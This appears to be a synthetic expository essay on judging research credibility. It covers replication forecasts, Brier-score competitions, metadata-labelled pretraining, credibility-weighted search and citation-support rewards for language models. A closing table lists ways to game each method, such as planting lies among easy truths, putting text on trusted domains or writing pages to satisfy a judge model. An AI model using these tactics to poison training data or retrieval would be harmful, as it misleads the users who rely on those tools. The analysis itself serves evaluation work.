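If half of all findings replicate and forecasters are equally good at predicting successes and failures, an accuracy of 73% gives a favourable forecast a likelihood ratio of 0.73/0.27, or 2.7. That is much higher than the 1.17 of the median indicator in SCORE, but far below the 9 needed to raise a probability from 50% to 90%. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and results, with a wide margin of error, and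 concluded that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting one.

Much of the information in these forecasts may come from the original paper's P value. Twardy (2021), who led Replication Markets, wrote that earlier markets had correctly predicted the outcomes of 73% of 103 replications and that a simple model based on P values did nearly as well. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimated the chance of replication from the original P value alone, and their forecasts had a lower average squared error than prediction markets.

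A finding with a P value of 0.05 has an estimated 10–25% chance, depending on the field, of being significant again in a replication of the same size. In experimental economics, the estimate is 25% at 0.05 and 40% at 0.01. An 80% chance requires a P value below 0.00006, which only about one in six of the findings examined had. Actual replications usually have larger samples, so they succeed more often.

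A finding that is unlikely to replicate can still probably be true. Vu and Faridani estimate that when a finding in experimental economics has a P value of 0.05, there is a 16% probability that the true effect is close to zero. A successful replication of the same size would lower that probability to 2%, but a failed one would raise it only to 21%, because small studies often miss real effects. A system that treats findings as false because they are unlikely to replicate would therefore reject many true ones.

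Automated forecasts have been less successful. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) built three systems for SCORE that learned to predict experts' judgements. The systems matched the spread of those judgements modestly well but failed to distinguish findings that replicated from those that didn't.

The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition, the Predicting Replicability Challenge, in which teams gave each claim a probability of replicating. The measure of success was the Brier score:

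Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts about whether claims will replicate. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A team that knows nothing can score 0.25 by forecasting 0.5 every time. A forecast of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 if the claim replicates but 0.81 if it doesn't, so the score penalizes overconfidence.

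| Round | Claims tested | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate, top fifth of forecasts | Replication rate, bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points above the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

About 55% of claims in round 2 replicated, so ranking in the top fifth had a likelihood ratio of about 2.9. In round 3, 46% replicated and the ratio was about 1.8. These figures somewhat overstate performance because they use each team's best model, which the organizers could identify only after the results were in. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, reports a median accuracy of 63% for round 2. The human forecasters in SCORE were more accurate, but they judged a different set of claims.

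The teams in round 2 could train on the results of round 1, and both rounds used claims from SCORE. Round 3 used claims from a project on health behaviour, and its most confident forecasts were too optimistic. The models may have learned a replication rate that didn't apply to the new field, although 41 claims are too few to be sure. The Center for Open Science wants models to score consistently below 0.20 before it considers them a practical way to evaluate research.

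Language models can also take the place of the participants in an experiment. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, had models answer the questions from 14 studies and checked whether the original effect appeared. Their main result was an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 77%, about the same as calling every study replicable would have scored. The model did flag three of the four failed replications among the 11 studies it could complete, but that sample is too small to be strong evidence.

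A more direct check is to repeat a paper's analysis on its original data. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, used language models to do this for 180 studies. Missing data limit this approach: according to the Center for Open Science, data were available for only 24% of 600 papers in SCORE. Of the 143 papers that researchers could test, 54% reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately. Repeating an analysis can expose a calculation error, but it can't show that a result arose by chance in the original sample, because it uses the same data.

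### Labelling training text by origin

Language models are usually trained on text with no label showing its source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes adding each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of pretraining. The last 10% uses plain text, because models trained only on labelled text do worse when the labels are missing.

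This method is meant to speed up learning, not to improve a model's judgement of sources, and the labels don't always help. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels can make a model worse at working out from a short prompt what kind of text it is reading.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can learn which tags to trust. They gave famous people made-up aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra" and on questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two random tags, one used only for statements that agreed with the answers and the other only for statements that didn't.

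The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, again with both tags but without any questions or answers. The model later answered questions about the new aliases better if the statements about them had carried the reliable tag. It had therefore learned more from the source with the better record, even though nothing in the new text showed which statements were true.

The effect was small but statistically significant, and it grew with the size of the model and the reliability of the tag. But in one test, the model learned even more from statements with a tag it had never seen, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain why. Training can therefore make a model trust a source, but it may not do so dependably.

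In this experiment, a reliable source was one that agreed with the other training text, but on the web a source can do that and still be wrong. If forty sites copy a false claim from another site, the original site agrees with a lot of other text, and a model could learn to trust its label. A developer could avoid this by putting an outside rating in the label, but the model's trust would then depend on whoever produced the rating.

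### Weighting sources when answering

Search tools can use ratings without retraining a model, for instance by replacing the citation count in a ranking formula with a credibility rating:

score = relevance + w × credibility

Suppose the clinic's page on herbal tea has a relevance of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.2, while a hospital's review of cold remedies has a relevance of 0.8 and a credibility of 0.9. With w = 0.2, the clinic's page scores 0.94 and the hospital's review scores 0.98, so the review ranks first. In 2024, Boyi Deng and colleagues proposed another approach, which reduces a language model's attention to passages with low credibility scores.

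Both approaches need a rating for every source, but many sources have none, including about half of those in Grossman and colleagues' credibility comparison. A developer must choose a default score for them. If unrated sites get a low score, the tool will bury specialist sites that no rater has looked at. If they get an average score, a dishonest publisher can escape a bad rating by moving to a new domain.

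### Rewarding answers that their sources support

Developers can also train a model to cite passages that support what it writes. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, included such a reward when they trained an open model with 8 billion parameters to search for sources and write long answers. A second language model acts as judge. For each claim, it decides whether the cited passage supports it fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0), and whether the passage is relevant (1 or 0). The claim's score is the harmonic mean of the two numbers, and the whole answer earns:

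reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of citations that match a retrieved passage

A fully supported claim scores 1, a partly supported one with a relevant passage scores 0.67, and a claim that needs a citation but has none scores 0. An answer with one of each and no invented citations averages 0.56 and earns a reward of 0.73. This reward is much higher for citations that support the text, whereas users' votes in Search Arena favoured irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. But an answer whose citations all exist and support nothing would still earn 0.4.

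Training with all the rewards raised the model's score from 72.3 to 88.3 on a science benchmark that also grades citations. The citation reward probably contributed little to this increase, because Shao and colleagues found comparable performance when they continued a training run with and without it. They attribute the gains to a different reward, based on criteria that a language model wrote for each question using search results.

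Even a perfect reward of this kind would measure whether the cited source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. If the model writes that herbal tea shortens colds by two days and cites the clinic's page, the judge finds the same statement there and gives full marks. If the model writes that there is no good evidence for the tea and cites a review that says only that the trials were small, it may get half marks for support, although its answer is closer to the truth. A claim taken from a retracted paper can also get full marks, because the paper still supports it. Accurate citations still help readers, who can check a claim much faster if the link leads to the passage it came from.

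### Improving citation counts

Some of the problems with citation counts come from comparing papers across different fields and years. The usual correction is to divide a paper's citations by the average for its field and year. A biology paper with 60 citations in a group that averages 40 scores 1.5, while a mathematics paper with 6 citations in a group that averages 2 scores 3. A search tool that uses these scores will no longer favour old papers and busy fields. But the correction doesn't change why people cite, so a fashionable but mistaken paper can still score well above average for its group.

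Another improvement is to separate citations that support a paper from those that dispute it. The citation index scite does this with software that analyzes the sentences around each citation. In the case that Greenberg studied, such labels would have made a doubtful claim look settled, because 97% of the citations that took a side were supportive.

Citations that dispute a paper may be more useful as warnings than as votes. At the 12% rate that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found, about six of the next 50 citations to a paper that had failed to replicate would contain a warning. A tool that counted votes would report that 88% of the citations raised no objection. If the tool showed the six passages to the model instead, the model could read the objections.

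### Who sets the standard and how to game it

Each method depends on a standard somebody chooses, as TrustRank depends on its hand-picked seeds. People would also try to manipulate each method if search tools or training pipelines relied on it. Nobody has tested most of these attacks, but they follow from how the methods work.

| Method | Where the standard comes from | A likely way to game it |
|---|---|---|
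| Scoring sources by their facts | A reference database or agreement among sources | Publish many easy truths with a few lies, or run several sites that differ slightly |
| Forecasting replication | The chosen definition of a successful replication | Report smaller P values or imitate the style of sound papers |
| Labelling text by origin | Agreement with other training text | Place text on a trusted domain |
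| Weighting by credibility | A ratings organization | Buy a well-rated site or keep opening new ones |
| Rewarding supported claims | A judge model that compares the claim with the passage | Publish a page that states the claim clearly |
| Classifying citations | The citing authors and a classifier | Publish papers that claim to confirm one another |

Replication forecasts have the advantage that a new experiment can show they were wrong, and clever wording in the original paper can't affect the new data. But whether a study counts as replicated depends on the standard used. The project that attempted 100 psychology replications found a significant effect in the same direction for 36% of the studies, and for 68% when it combined the original and new data. A model trained on one of these definitions would predict the other poorly.

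The philosopher Carole Lee discusses this example in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism* (2026) and warns that people tend to describe a narrow measure in broader terms and then use it for purposes it doesn't suit. The journal impact factor began as a way to help librarians choose which journals to buy, but people later used it to judge individual articles and their authors. People could misuse a replication forecast in the same way if a search tool displayed it as a general "credibility score", since the forecast doesn't assess whether the study measured the right thing or whether its result applies to the user's question.
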